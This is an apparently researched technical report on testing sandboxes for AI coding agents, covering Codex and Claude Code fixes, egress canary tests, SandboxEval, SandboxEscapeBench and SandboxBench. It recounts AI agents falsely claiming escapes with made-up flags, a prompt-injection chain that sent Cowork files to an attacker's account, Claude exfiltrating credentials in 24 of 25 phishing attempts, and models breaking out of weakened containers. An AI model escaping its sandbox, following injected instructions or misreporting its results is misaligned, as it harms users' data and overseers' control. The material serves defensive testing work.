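In February 2026 OpenAI extended Codex's network filter to block another family of system calls. The seven probes could not have exposed this gap in the earlier filter, because they use everyday tools that reach the network in the ordinary way. The file listing in *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026) shows that the change altered the source folder but not the test folder, which was last changed two days earlier. A small child program that makes one of the newly blocked calls and reports the error number would fill this gap in the tests.

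Another flaw was that Codex protected the `.codex` folder only if it already existed, so a command in a project without one could create it and write the first files. The fix, described in *linux sandbox*, protects the path even when nothing is there yet. OpenAI added tests in which the child process tries to create the missing folder. A test could not have found the flaw if its set-up routine created the folder first, as such a routine naturally would.

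Missing folders caused the opposite problem in March. Codex refused to start the sandbox if a folder on the list of writable folders did not exist, which affected people who share one configuration between Windows and Linux. OpenAI's developer viyatb-oai (2026) made Codex skip such folders in *fix(linux-sandbox): ignore missing writable roots* and added tests. The change looks safe, since skipping a writable folder takes access away. A suite also needs a missing-folder test for the list of protected folders, because skipping one of those leaves access in place.

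Two changes in April also came with tests. The first corrected faults in how Codex resolves symbolic links, which are file-system entries that point to another path. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026) records new Linux tests for links to writable and protected folders, including nested links that could lead out of the permitted area. The second change, described in OpenAI's record of 16 April in *codex-linux-sandbox*, extended the patterns users write to make certain files unreadable. Codex's own file tools already supported these patterns, and the jail began to enforce them on shell commands too. The new tests run through both tools the model uses to start commands. A test of the file tools alone would have passed while a shell command could still read the file.

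### When the jail cannot start

If its sandbox is unavailable, Claude Code continues without one unless `failIfUnavailable` is set, whereas Codex's response depends on the fault. viyatb-oai lists most of these responses and adds the one for the network proxy in *feat(linux-sandbox): implement proxy-only egress via TCP-UDS-TCP bridge*.

| Fault on Linux | What Codex does |
|---|---|
| Bubblewrap is not installed | Warns the user and uses a copy built into Codex |
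| Bubblewrap cannot create a user namespace, a kernel feature it needs | Warns the user at startup |
| The computer runs WSL1, an early Linux layer for Windows | Refuses commands that need the bubblewrap jail |
| The search for files that must be unreadable fails | Stops building the jail |
| Proxy-only mode finds no usable proxy address | Fails closed |

Codex has sometimes run commands in a weaker sandbox when it could not set up the full one. After the change of January 2026, if the kernel refused to create a user namespace, Codex skipped the step that makes certain folders read-only and continued with Landlock and seccomp. OpenAI described the aim as keeping at least the Landlock protections when the rest of the set-up failed. By April, Codex used Landlock, the older method, only if the user asked for it and only for policies that it could enforce in full.

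Ubuntu 24.04 can block user namespaces even after the user has installed bubblewrap. OpenAI tells users to load an extra profile for AppArmor, Ubuntu's access-control system. If that does not help, they can turn off AppArmor's restriction on user namespaces, but this removes that protection from the whole machine.

Codex also has a full-access mode without a sandbox, which an organisation can forbid. According to *Codex CLI Network Security* (Vaughan, 2026), administrators list the permitted sandbox modes in `requirements.toml`, and a list with only "read-only" and "workspace-write" rules out full access. This stops developers from choosing to work without the sandbox, but it doesn't show that the sandbox started.

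Testers can check all these cases by causing the fault on purpose. The harness hides the bubblewrap program or blocks user namespaces, then asks the agent to run a command that writes a random marker outside the workspace. The test fails if the marker appears there. The harness must also record whether the agent refused the command, used its substitute or ran the command with fewer restrictions, because only the last case removes some of the users' protection without an obvious failure.

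### Failures around a sandbox that worked

The most serious failures in Anthropic's account involved no broken kernel feature or virtual machine. One affected Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work that runs its code in a virtual machine. Cowork's proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, since the product cannot work without them. An outside researcher reported this sequence of events:

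1. The user's workspace contains a malicious file with hidden instructions and an access key that belongs to the attacker.
2. Claude follows the instructions and reads other files in the workspace.
3. Claude sends those files to Anthropic's file-storage service, using the attacker's key.
4. The proxy checks the destination, finds it on the list and lets the request through.
5. The files arrive in the attacker's Anthropic account.

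The data left the sandbox even though every part of the sandbox worked as specified. Anthropic concluded that approving a domain grants access to every function at that domain, including functions that store data for strangers. It added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the session token issued to that machine. The servers could not make this check because they cannot distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's request.

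Anthropic draws a broader lesson about software that a company writes for itself, because its custom allowlist proxy failed while its hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines), seccomp and gVisor (a container sandbox made by Google) were dependable. The defects in Codex and sandbox-runtime fit this pattern, since most arose in the code that turns a user's policy into instructions for bubblewrap, Seatbelt or seccomp. The evidence is limited because Anthropic is describing its own products and its account cannot include unreported flaws. Still, it gives developers a good reason to concentrate their tests on the layer they wrote, and to test it together with the components beneath it.

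Some of Claude Code's flaws took effect before any command reached the sandbox. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before the user agreed to trust a folder. In the most direct case, Claude Code ran a command from a downloaded project's settings file during startup. An escape test that starts with a child process inside the sandbox would miss this. A suitable test opens a hostile project, leaves the trust prompt unanswered and checks whether a marker appears outside the project.

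An exercise in February 2026 showed that the model itself can hardly be relied on to stop such losses. An Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like a routine task but included instructions to read a file of cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic argues that only limits on file access and outbound network traffic can stop this kind of attack, because the instruction comes from the user and looks legitimate. When staff later discussed the prompt on Slack, they added a canary string to the conversation so they would notice if an internal agent picked up the prompt.

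### What a canary test of egress has to check

A test that only asks whether a forbidden address is unreachable would have missed the loss of data through Anthropic's own domain, and with the wrong policy it would also have missed the sandbox-runtime flaw. An egress test needs several runs, each with a fresh canary and each with a receiving end that the testers control:

1. **No jail.** The child sends the canary to the testers' listener, and it must arrive. This is the positive control.
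2. **An empty list of allowed domains.** The child repeats the attempt, and nothing may arrive.
3. **One allowed domain.** A request to that domain must succeed, and the listener must still receive nothing. A proxy that blocks everything would fail this run.
4. **An allowed service, but the wrong account.** The child sends the canary to the allowed service with the key of a second account that the testers own. The harness then searches that account for it.
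5. **A stopped proxy.** With the proxy switched off, the child must have no other way out.

The fourth run needs a different oracle. Even after a breach, the proxy's log would show an ordinary request to an approved address and the listener would receive nothing, so both would suggest a pass. Only the canary in the second account would prove the breach. The harness should also make a normal request with the correct token, to confirm that the proxy is checking the token and not just blocking the service.

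The canary may arrive altered. In the phishing exercise, the prompt included an instruction for Claude to encode the credentials, so a harness that searched only for the exact string would have missed them. Searching for common encodings helps, but a child program can change data in more ways than a harness can list. Counting any new data as a breach is safer for the listener and the second account, which should receive nothing from inside the jail.

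The fourth run also has to cover each function of the approved service that can store or forward data, because a proxy may block one and miss another. The service can gain functions while the sandbox stays the same, and Anthropic warns that the owner of a remote tool can change how it behaves after a user has approved it. Testers therefore need to repeat this run when an approved service changes, as well as when they change the sandbox.

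## SandboxEval: 51 probes of an AI evaluation platform

Codex and Claude Code need a sandbox to protect the user's computer. Organisations that evaluate AI models need similar protection for their own servers, because scoring a model often means running code written by the model or an outsider. In March 2025 Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues published SandboxEval, a suite of 51 test scenarios that check whether an evaluation platform can run such code safely. They tried it on Dyff, an open-source platform from UL's Digital Safety Research Institute, and the people who configure Dyff used the results to review their settings.

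The final SandboxEval suite consists of Python scripts that the researchers wrote by hand, and its results are about the platform. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of the field, misleadingly presents the suite as a way to evaluate the safety of language models.

### Dyff's jail

Dyff's users upload scripts that analyse the inputs and outputs of AI models, and they can publish the findings as evaluation reports. Dyff's maintainers also want to assess models that write code, which may involve running malicious programs. Dyff runs on Kubernetes and gives each untrusted job its own pod, with several layers of protection:

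- The code runs as an ordinary user, without administrator rights.
- A network policy blocks all traffic except connections to a few addresses inside the cluster that Kubernetes needs.
- gVisor separates the program from the host machine's kernel.
- Kubernetes limits the job's running time and its use of resources.
- The job receives a read-only copy of its data, and only after Dyff has checked that the user may see it.

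gVisor works by emulating the host's resources, so a program deals with the emulation and not with the host itself. OpenAI chose it for an earlier sandbox, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), because an ordinary container can share resources with its host, and a malicious program might use them to compromise the host. OpenAI added firewall rules that blocked all connections except those needed to control the experiment.

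Dyff's maintainers publish this configuration with the source code, but readers can't tell from it whether the cluster enforces the network policy. The SandboxEval probes test the live system.

### What the probes tried and what Dyff allowed

The researchers ran harmless probes directly but used safer substitutes for many of the others, in case the sandbox was badly misconfigured.

| Group | What the probes cover | How the researchers ran them | Result on Dyff |
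|---|---|---|---|
| System information | Platform, processor, memory, disks, network, environment variables, sensors, users and processes | Directly | Denied for sensors, other users and their processes; accessed for the rest |
| Directories | The working, parent and root directories | Directly | Accessed |
| File metadata | Owners, permissions and attributes | Directly | Accessed |
| File changes | Modifying, moving or deleting files | Mostly by checking access rights | Only `/proc` and `/tmp` writable |
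| External communication | Ping, address lookups, web requests, file transfer, remote login, email, messaging and cloud storage | Directly or by a substitute | All denied |
| Dangerous operations | Using up resources, flooding the network, filling the disk, damaging the root file system, gaining privileges and shutting the system down | Often by a substitute | All denied |

An "accessed" result does not necessarily mean that the jail failed. A program has to read its own working directory, `/tmp` exists for temporary files, and `/proc` mainly contains information about the user's own running processes. The researchers searched directories up to ten levels deep and counted 5,901 writable files, but still had to judge whether any offered a way out. They concluded that none of the accessible directories gave an easy route to the host.

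The most worrying result was that some environment variables contained keys, IP addresses and hashes. The Dyff team reviewed whether the job needed them. Even with the network blocked, an untrusted script could probably copy a key into its output, and the key would leak when the report was published. The SandboxEval results don't include a test for this. A tester could check by placing a canary in an environment variable and searching the finished report for it.

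The system information also needs a closer look, because SandboxEval would report "accessed" for a readable memory size whether it belonged to the jail or the host. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), which calls SandboxEval the closest precedent for a sandbox test suite, uses a more informative rule. It compares 28 items of information read inside each of five sandboxes with the values on the host. With gVisor, 21 items differed from the host's, four were unreadable, one was inconclusive, and two leaked the host's total memory and the product name in its firmware.

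The Dyff researchers concluded that the system information was generally confined to the container. The two gVisor leaks came from another machine, so they don't prove that Dyff had the same leaks, but its maintainers can compare those two values.

### What "denied" can mean

Each SandboxEval probe ends with one of three statuses. The status is "accessed" if the code runs and returns the expected outcome, "denied" if it hits a permission-related error or fails to return the expected outcome, and "unknown" if the researchers cannot determine what happened.

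SandboxEval defines "denied" so broadly that a "denied" result doesn't prove the sandbox refused anything. A probe with a misspelt function name fits the definition because it stops before attempting anything and doesn't return an expected outcome. A request to a server that is down also fits. Chromium's Windows tests would give a failed launch and a missing file separate codes, but SandboxEval can count both as "denied".

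The sensor result shows how this might happen without any mistake in the code. Many virtual machines have no temperature sensor that a program can read. On such a machine, a probe would find nothing even without a jail, and "denied" would only mean that the sensor was missing. The published results don't show whether Dyff's machines had a readable sensor.

They also contain no "unknown" entries, so readers can't tell from the summary whether every probe ran properly or some faults were counted as "denied". Andronchik and Lokhmakov avoid this ambiguity by recording "inconclusive" and "skipped" separately from "pass" and "fail". For example, if a program has full administrator rights both inside the sandbox and on the host, they record the match as inconclusive, because the two set-ups could match by coincidence.

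A harness that counts only permission errors as blocks would miss some blocked network probes. Firewalls often discard forbidden traffic without replying, so the program waits until it times out, just as it would if the remote server were switched off. The harness therefore has to count some timeouts as blocks, and it needs other evidence that the server was available.

A program that contacts a server by name must first look up its numeric address. If the jail blocks that lookup, probes for web, email and file transfer may all stop there, without testing whether the jail would block the connection itself. A hostile program that already knows the address could skip the lookup, so *RecreationWorld* (2026), a set of test environments for agents that operate computers, includes probes that contact public numeric addresses directly.

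### The research laptop as a positive control

The researchers also ran the communication tests directly on a research laptop, where all of them succeeded. They presented this mainly as a warning to people who run untrusted code on their own computers, but it is also a positive control for the Dyff results.

The laptop run showed that the scripts could make their connections, that the credentials worked and that the remote services accepted the requests. Without it, the researchers might have credited the network policy if the cloud-storage probe had failed on Dyff because of an expired password. The laptop run therefore makes the communication results much stronger evidence than SandboxEval's definition of "denied" would provide alone.

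However, the laptop differs from a Dyff container in other ways besides lacking a jail. It may have Python packages that the container lacks, and its user may have rights to send pings that an ordinary container user does not. A missing package would produce "accessed" on the laptop and "denied" on Dyff, just as an effective network policy would. A closer control would be to run the same container image on the same cluster, as the same user, with only the network policy removed. If the probes succeeded without the policy and failed once it was restored, the policy would almost certainly be the cause.

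The laptop comparison also covers only part of the suite. The researchers report that attempts to restart or shut down the system succeeded on the laptop too, but they give no laptop results for sensors, other users or most of the other dangerous operations.

The published results also don't include any attempt to reach the cluster addresses that Dyff's network policy allows. Those addresses should have their own probes, because data can leave through an approved address, as it did from Claude Cowork.

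### What the substitutes leave untested

For the file-change probes, the researchers mostly checked the user's access rights instead of changing files. If the user had permission to write to a file, the researchers inferred that the user could modify it. This protects the machine during the test but doesn't show whether a real write would succeed.

A permission check doesn't always show whether a file can be changed. Landlock, for instance, can stop a program from opening a file for writing while an ordinary permission check still gives "writable", which raises a false alarm. The opposite error is more serious. The user may have no right to change a file, but a more privileged service might change it on the user's behalf, and a check of the user's own rights would miss this.

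The random-marker check suggested for Codex's forbidden-write test would show the result of a real write and risk only a disposable file.

The researchers inferred some of the network and resource results from others. If the jail blocked connections, they took this to mean that web requests would probably fail. The attempt to flood the network with requests failed because Dyff blocked outgoing traffic, so that result adds little independent evidence. If someone later allowed one external address, the jail might not limit how much traffic a program could send there.

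The disk result is harder to interpret. SandboxEval treats the ability to write random bytes to a directory as a possible sign that a program could fill the disk. Dyff's jobs could write to `/tmp`, yet the summary lists disk exhaustion as denied. That may well be correct, because Dyff limits each container's resources. But the only convincing test is to write up to the limit on a disposable machine and confirm that the jail stops the program there. Chromium's memory test works this way.

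*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) shows why real attempts matter. It describes a local system for evaluating small coding agents, which runs their code in containers. The first two versions had passed all their scripted escape tests, but a job reserved 10 GiB of the host's disk space in 0.005 seconds in the first, and another reserved 6 GiB in 0.012 seconds in the second. Checking that a directory is writable would not have shown how much space a job could reserve or how quickly.

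Rabin and colleagues acknowledge that their substitutes don't show for certain what the real actions would do, and they treat the results as indications of risk. This approach is reasonable for a first inspection of a live platform, where a successful shutdown test could interrupt other people's work. Testers could run many of the real actions on a separate copy of the platform.

### Probes written by Code Llama

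The researchers also tried to generate the probes automatically. They used three 7-billion-parameter versions of Code Llama, a family of code-writing models: the general version, one specialised in Python, and one trained to follow instructions. In the prompt, they gave the model a malicious action and the first line of a Python function, and asked it to write the function. Each model made ten attempts at each of the 51 scenarios, or 510 attempts per model.

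On average, only 16.47% of the outputs were syntactically valid, meaning Python could parse them. Many contained explanations mixed with the code. After the researchers removed this text, the share rose to 40.13%, and the Python version did best at 45.0%. The models, including the version trained for safer use, produced at least one syntactically valid program for every scenario.

When the researchers ran the programs with valid syntax on Dyff, most were still unsuitable for direct execution. Many were missing imports (the lines that load the libraries a program needs), had bad indentation or used made-up values where the test needed real ones. The researchers found the outcomes hard to assess and based their published results on the handwritten probes.

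SandboxEval does not publish statuses for the generated programs, so the statuses in the table are inferred from its definitions, for a machine with no jail.

| Fault in the generated probe | What would probably happen | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| A missing import | Python stops with an error before the attempt | Denied |
| A made-up server name | The address lookup fails | Denied |
| A function that nothing calls | The script ends without output | Denied or unknown |
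| Invalid syntax | Python never starts the attempt | Denied or unknown |
| A success message printed after every error | The output looks like a success | Accessed |

The first two faults would look like good protection, the middle two might too, and only the last would raise an alarm. Even after the clean-up, about 60% of the generated programs did not parse. If a harness counted each of those as "denied", it would report that the jail had blocked about 305 of a model's 510 attempts even if no jail existed. Code Llama is an old model, and current models make far fewer such mistakes, but a single missing import would still produce a false "denied" in that harness.

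A control run without the jail would eliminate most of these probes. Inside the jail, having each probe print a line just before its attempt would reveal a missing import, because the probe would stop before printing the line.

### Later tests of evaluation platforms

Later researchers have mostly written their own probes for similar purposes. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) has a different purpose. Its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, measures how well AI agents escape from deliberately weakened containers, rather than whether an evaluator's own platform is secure.

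SandboxEval's published results describe one Dyff instance, and a later configuration change could make them obsolete. Some newer systems therefore test the sandbox before every run. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents under increasingly strict security policies. Before each run, probes check that every restriction is active, and the system fails closed if one is not. The researchers log and exclude attempts with faulty set-ups, then repeat them until they have three valid trials, so that a broken sandbox does not affect an agent's score.

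The check in *RecreationWorld* runs under the same account as the agent, because another account might have different permissions. It tests that the agent cannot read protected paths but can write to its workspace. A successful write shows that the probe runs and that the jail does not block everything. However, a misspelt protected path would also pass the check, because a missing file is unreadable too.

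*Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) uses canary tokens and known test inputs to make its results less ambiguous. Its probes check only whether a control works at a basic level. It labels each probe "pass", "fail" or "mixed", none of which clearly identifies a test that never ran.

Nguyen looked for weaknesses that probes inside a container can miss. AI agents built the system, and separate AI agents attacked it. The first version passed all 52 scripted attacks, and the second passed all 60 after corrections to the tests, but each still had four demonstrated high-severity weaknesses. The third passed 98 tests but had one more such weakness. The nine weaknesses came from resource limits, the model server and steps in which the host handled files that the agent had written, and none involved breaking the container's own isolation. The seventh version passed 200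 tests, and the attacking agents found no remaining weaknesses of high or medium severity. Nguyen notes that this verification did not involve human review.

The published SandboxEval probes test Dyff's container from the inside, so they could miss the same kind of weakness in whatever Dyff does with a job's files afterwards. A harness could test for this by having a hostile script leave specially prepared files in its output, letting the platform process them as usual, and then checking the host for changed files or leaked canaries.

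## SandboxEscapeBench and SandboxBench: AI agents sent after a planted flag

SandboxEscapeBench tests how well an AI agent can escape a sandbox, whereas SandboxEval tests the sandbox itself. The testers put the agent inside a sandbox they have weakened and tell it to fetch a flag from outside. An agent that retrieves the flag has shown it can escape a sandbox with that kind of weakness.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, puts SandboxEscapeBench and SandboxEval in the same category, but a blocked attempt counts in the platform's favour in SandboxEval and against the agent in SandboxEscapeBench. If an attack fails because a component is missing, the sandbox looks stronger in SandboxEval and the agent looks weaker in SandboxEscapeBench, and either result could mislead people who rely on sandboxes.

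### A weak container inside a virtual machine

Marchand and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford built SandboxEscapeBench. Its 18 scenarios span three layers of the software that runs containers, and each is based on a publicly documented type of weakness.

| Layer | Scenarios | Examples of planted weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration, which starts and manages containers across machines | 4 | Excessive permissions in the control system, flaws in management tools |
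| Runtime, which creates each container | 8 | Too many privileges, an exposed control interface, old flaws in the runtime |
| Kernel, which containers share with their host | 6 | Visible host processes, old kernel flaws |

The container runs inside a virtual machine, and the flag is a file in the virtual machine's file system. From inside the container, the virtual machine looks like the host. An agent that breaks out can read the flag but is still cut off from the computer that runs the evaluation, so the researchers can watch a real escape without putting their own systems at risk.

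The agent has a shell and, in most scenarios, administrator rights inside the container. It has an internet connection but no search tool. The prompt includes an instruction to escape the container and the location of the flag, but not which weakness the researchers planted. The agent runs a command, reads the output and chooses the next command, until it submits the flag or reaches its limit on tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The harness accepts a submission only if it exactly matches the flag.

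Marchand and colleagues wrote a reference solution for each scenario, a script that exploits the planted weakness and retrieves the flag. They also ran the evaluation after giving the model the script. This positive control rules out an impossible task as the reason an agent fails. It needs repeating whenever someone changes a scenario, because closing one route to the flag may also close the intended one.

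### Four routes the researchers had not planned

During development, models found four ways to reach the flag that bypassed the planted weakness. In two, the agent logged in to the virtual machine over the network, once with a default password and once with a default key that anyone can download. In the other two, it used a different kernel flaw from the one the scenario was meant to test. To block these routes, the researchers disabled password logins, replaced the default key, and changed the kernel settings and container privileges.

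The harness correctly counted all four as escapes, since the agent had left the container and fetched the real flag. Someone testing a jail would want that result. But Marchand and colleagues wanted to measure whether a model could exploit a particular weakness, and the flag alone can't show which route the agent took, so they also check the transcripts of successful runs for unplanned routes.

One result in the paper may reflect this problem. The main text reports no successes for the first group of models at the two highest difficulty levels, but the full results list two successes by Claude Opus 4.5 in five attempts at one of the hardest kernel scenarios. Opus 4.5 had found one of the four shortcuts in that scenario, so the two successes may not show the skill the scenario was designed to measure.

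### Results by model and layer

Each model attempted each scenario five times. The layer scores below are averages of the success rates that Marchand and colleagues published for individual scenarios, and the last column gives the overall rate they published. The table omits two small versions of GPT-5.

| Model | Token budget per attempt | Orchestration | Runtime | Kernel | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
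| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 65% | 93% | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 25% | 93% | 67% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 30% | 90% | 57% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 30% | 78% | 70% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 25% | 75% | 37% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 25% | 73% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5 million | 25% | 65% | 17% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 25% | 35% | 17% | 27% |
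| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 5% | 25% | 17% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5 million | 0% | 33% | 3% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 10% | 18% | 17% | 16% |

The low orchestration scores don't show that this layer is safer, because it has only four scenarios and three of them are among the five the researchers rated hardest. GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in every completed attempt at the six easiest scenarios, which mostly involve ordinary configuration mistakes. Such mistakes arise easily in developer tools and hastily built test environments, according to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, so these results matter more for everyday practice than the results for kernel attacks.

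A security expert rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 to 5, and two others rated them independently. Their agreement was good (0.816 on a scale where 1 is perfect), although each pair gave the same rating to only 9 to 11 of the 18 scenarios. The ratings were a poor predictor of Mythos Preview's success rate. It succeeded in 87% of attempts at level 5 but 30% at level 4, which has only two scenarios.

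Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved 10 of the 18 scenarios at least once. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved all 18 at least once, and Marchand and colleagues concluded that it had saturated the public benchmark. But Mythos Preview had 40 times as many tokens per attempt, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the better model and how much from the extra tokens.

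The public scenarios can now show little about stronger models except how reliably they succeed. AISI keeps a private set for its own evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, but that is a different test, so the score can't substitute for results on these scenarios or be added to the table.

### Budgets, prices and crashes

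Across all scenarios combined, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase added a similar number of percentage points. In some scenarios, nearly all successes needed about the same number of tokens, so an attacker would do better to run longer attempts. In others, successes came after runs of widely varying length, and many separate attempts might work better.

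Many attempts with the smaller budget cost about $1 each, so even an unreliable attacker is a threat because it can try repeatedly. GPT-5.2 escaped in one of five attempts in a scenario with an excessive privilege. If its true success rate were 20% and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would cost roughly $10 and have a 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, chance of at least one escape. But five attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for one success in five is 4% to 62%, and even zero successes in five would be compatible with a rate of 43%.

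The researchers also ran GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 with a hint that named the weakness. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, the hint greatly improved both models' results, so finding the weakness was a large part of the difficulty. With more tokens, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard scenarios but made little difference to GPT-5. Hiding the details of a configuration therefore gives little protection against some attackers once they have time to explore.

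In the 100-million-token runs, agents sometimes crashed their own sandbox while attacking it and could then do nothing more. This happened in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, 20 of 31 for Opus 4.6, 19 of 30 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 15 of 32 for GPT-5.5.

Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure, because in a real system it would attract attention and end the attack. This is sensible for estimating the risk from one attempt, but it may understate Mythos Preview's skill, since that model never failed while its sandbox was still working. Success on the harder scenarios levelled off at large budgets, but the crashes make it unclear whether the models had reached their limit.

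### False claims of success, and agents that gave up

DeepSeek-R1 often reported escapes that had not happened. In one transcript, it described the steps of a successful attack and submitted a made-up flag. It submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per attempt, and 94 in the worst case.

The researchers used a Claude model to read one transcript for each combination of model and scenario. Among the failed attempts, these were the shares in which the agent falsely claimed success:

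| Model | False claims among failed attempts |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 20.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini | 0% |

The samples are small, at most 18 transcripts per model, so 86.7% must be 13 of 15. Even so, an oracle that relied on the agent's own account would have recorded many escapes that never happened. Requiring the exact flag prevents this, provided the agent can't guess or remember it. One transcript in the paper includes the flag, a short English phrase. If the public scenarios still use that phrase, a model trained on the paper could submit it without leaving the container, and only checking the transcript would reveal the false success.

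Other failures had more to do with willingness than skill. GPT-5.2 stopped before its budget ran out in 92.3% of its failures, and in about 46% of its attempts it used language that looked like a refusal, often asking for proof of authorisation. Marchand and colleagues suggest a change in training may explain why it scored so far below the older GPT-5. Its reluctance probably accounts for part of the gap. An agent that could escape may therefore score low because it declined to, and a high-scoring agent might not try to escape unless told to.

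### SandboxBench and its separate verifier

SandboxBench, from the UK AI Security Institute, has 15 challenges. In eight, the agent must break out of a container. In three, it must send a secret past a network restriction, and in four, it must find credentials planted inside the container. Seven of the escape challenges have a deliberate misconfiguration. The eighth uses a default container with no planted weakness, so an agent should fail unless it finds a new flaw.

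In the escape challenges, the agent has to write a given marker to a given path on the host. A second container, the verifier, has read-only access to the host's temporary directory. After the attempt, the scorer uses the verifier to check that the file is at the right path and contains the right text. The agent's claims don't affect the result, and a marker written inside the agent's own container doesn't count.

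Under this rule, an agent that can read every file on the host but can't write to it is scored as "Contained", although it could steal passwords and keys. SandboxEscapeBench would count this as a successful escape, because the agent only has to read the flag. A complete jail test needs both a secret the agent can try to read and a place it can try to write.

SandboxBench's first results also show the value of a reference solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 11 of the 15 challenges with hints in the prompt. One challenge it failed involved loading code into the kernel, but the container lacked the files needed to compile that code. Another involved a cloud service that reveals credentials, but the test environment didn't include a mock service. A reference solution would probably have failed both challenges and alerted the developers before they tested any model.

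GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all passed the same five of the seven misconfigured escape challenges. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so with these hints the challenges barely distinguish weak agents from strong ones.

Users can also replace the weak container with their own, which makes SandboxBench a test of the jail again. The documentation recommends this and says a secure sandbox should score "Contained" throughout. It also notes that "Contained" can mean either that the sandbox blocked the technique or that the agent never properly attempted it.

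Two controls would help separate these cases. The tester can run the same agent with the same prompts in the original weak container, where it should escape. The tester can also write a marker on the host by hand and confirm that the verifier finds it, because a verifier checking the wrong directory would miss a real breach.

### Why the secret should be new for each run

The secret in SandboxBench's three network challenges is fixed and published, so an agent could repeat it from memory. Suppose an agent obtains the secret in 10% of runs and repeats it from memory in 2% of the others. Of every 1,000 runs, 100 would be real successes and 18 false ones, so about 15% of the reported successes would be wrong. If the harness draws a random 128-bit string for each run, the agent can't have memorized it, and false successes almost disappear. A random marker would also help in the escape challenges,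 where the verifier could otherwise accept a file left over from an earlier run.

A random secret doesn't always prevent false passes. In the network challenges, the secret is in a file inside the container, and the scorer checks the agent's output for it. The agent is supposed to send the secret to a public website that repeats whatever it receives. But going by the documentation, it could apparently pass by just reading the file and printing the secret. Gemini 2.5 Pro's three passes out of three are therefore weak evidence that data got past the restrictions. Finding a random secret in the log of a server that the testers control would be stronger evidence.

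The credential-finding challenges have the same weakness. The agent must output at least two planted secrets, and one example is a sample access key from Amazon's documentation.

### Edera's report of zero escapes

Edera sells a product that runs each container workload in a small virtual machine, called a zone, with its own kernel. In its *Container Escape Benchmark*, Edera runs the 18 SandboxEscapeBench scenarios against this product and announces "Zero Escapes", but its detailed results count 16 scenarios as blocked and one as mitigated. In the remaining scenario, which gave the zone access to the host's files, the testers read the host's password hashes and changed its list of scheduled jobs.

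Edera excludes that scenario from its headline because the operator chose to share the files, and it advises customers to forbid such sharing. The exclusion fairly reflects what the product promises, but SandboxEscapeBench deliberately includes operators' mistakes, so the attempt was an escape under the benchmark's rule.

The headline comparison with Docker, the standard container software, is also misleading. Edera states that AI models escaped Docker 18 times, but its text refers to the first results for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, and neither model had solved all 18 scenarios. Edera itself notes that models consistently failed at some of the kernel attacks. The reference solutions did show that all 18 scenarios could be exploited.

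Edera ran 14 scenarios on a live cluster and judged the other four from the product's architecture. In many of the scenarios, the planted weakness no longer existed when the attack began.

| Planted weakness | What happened to it on Edera | What the lack of an escape shows |
|---|---|---|
| Visible host processes | Edera ignored the setting | The zone did not expose those processes |
| Exposed runtime control interface | The interface did not exist | Nothing was there to attack |
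| Flaws in a common container runtime | Edera does not use that runtime | These flaws do not apply |
| Old kernel flaws | The zone had a newer kernel | The flaws had been fixed |
| Excessive privileges | Present, and usable inside the zone | The separate kernel contained the attack |
| Access to the host's files | Present | None: the attack succeeded |

Edera deserves credit for a design that protects customers by avoiding whole classes of attack, but that isn't evidence that the boundary around the zone is strong. A plain Docker container on a host with the same new kernel would also resist the old kernel attacks. The privilege scenarios are the most informative, because there the attack took effect and changed only the zone's kernel. Edera also tried to start a zone that shared the host's network, but the product refused to run it, so that attempt didn't test the boundary.

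A control like the one suggested for Dyff would settle much of this, but Edera doesn't describe running one. The testers would run the same workload and attack on the same cluster under an ordinary container runtime, with the same kind of flag on the host, and the attack should succeed there.

For the kernel flaws, the control needs an extra step. Edera lets customers choose the kernel for each zone, so the testers could choose an old one with the flaw. They would then place one random flag where only an attacker who controls the zone's kernel can read it, and another on the host. If the attacker returned only the first flag, that would show that the attack worked and that the outer wall stopped it. Edera argues that the wall would hold, but it bases that on the architecture.

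Edera's separate trial with Claude Opus 4.6 comes closer to a real test of the sandbox's isolation. The model had administrator rights in a zone with full privileges, access to Edera's documentation and help from the staff, but it spent days trying to read a flag on the host and failed. This is useful evidence, although Edera doesn't report the number of attempts or the token budget, and mentions no check that the flag could be fetched in a weaker set-up. Mythos Preview later did considerably better than Opus 4.6 on SandboxEscapeBench, so the result also needs updating.

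### Making the environment harder to break than the target

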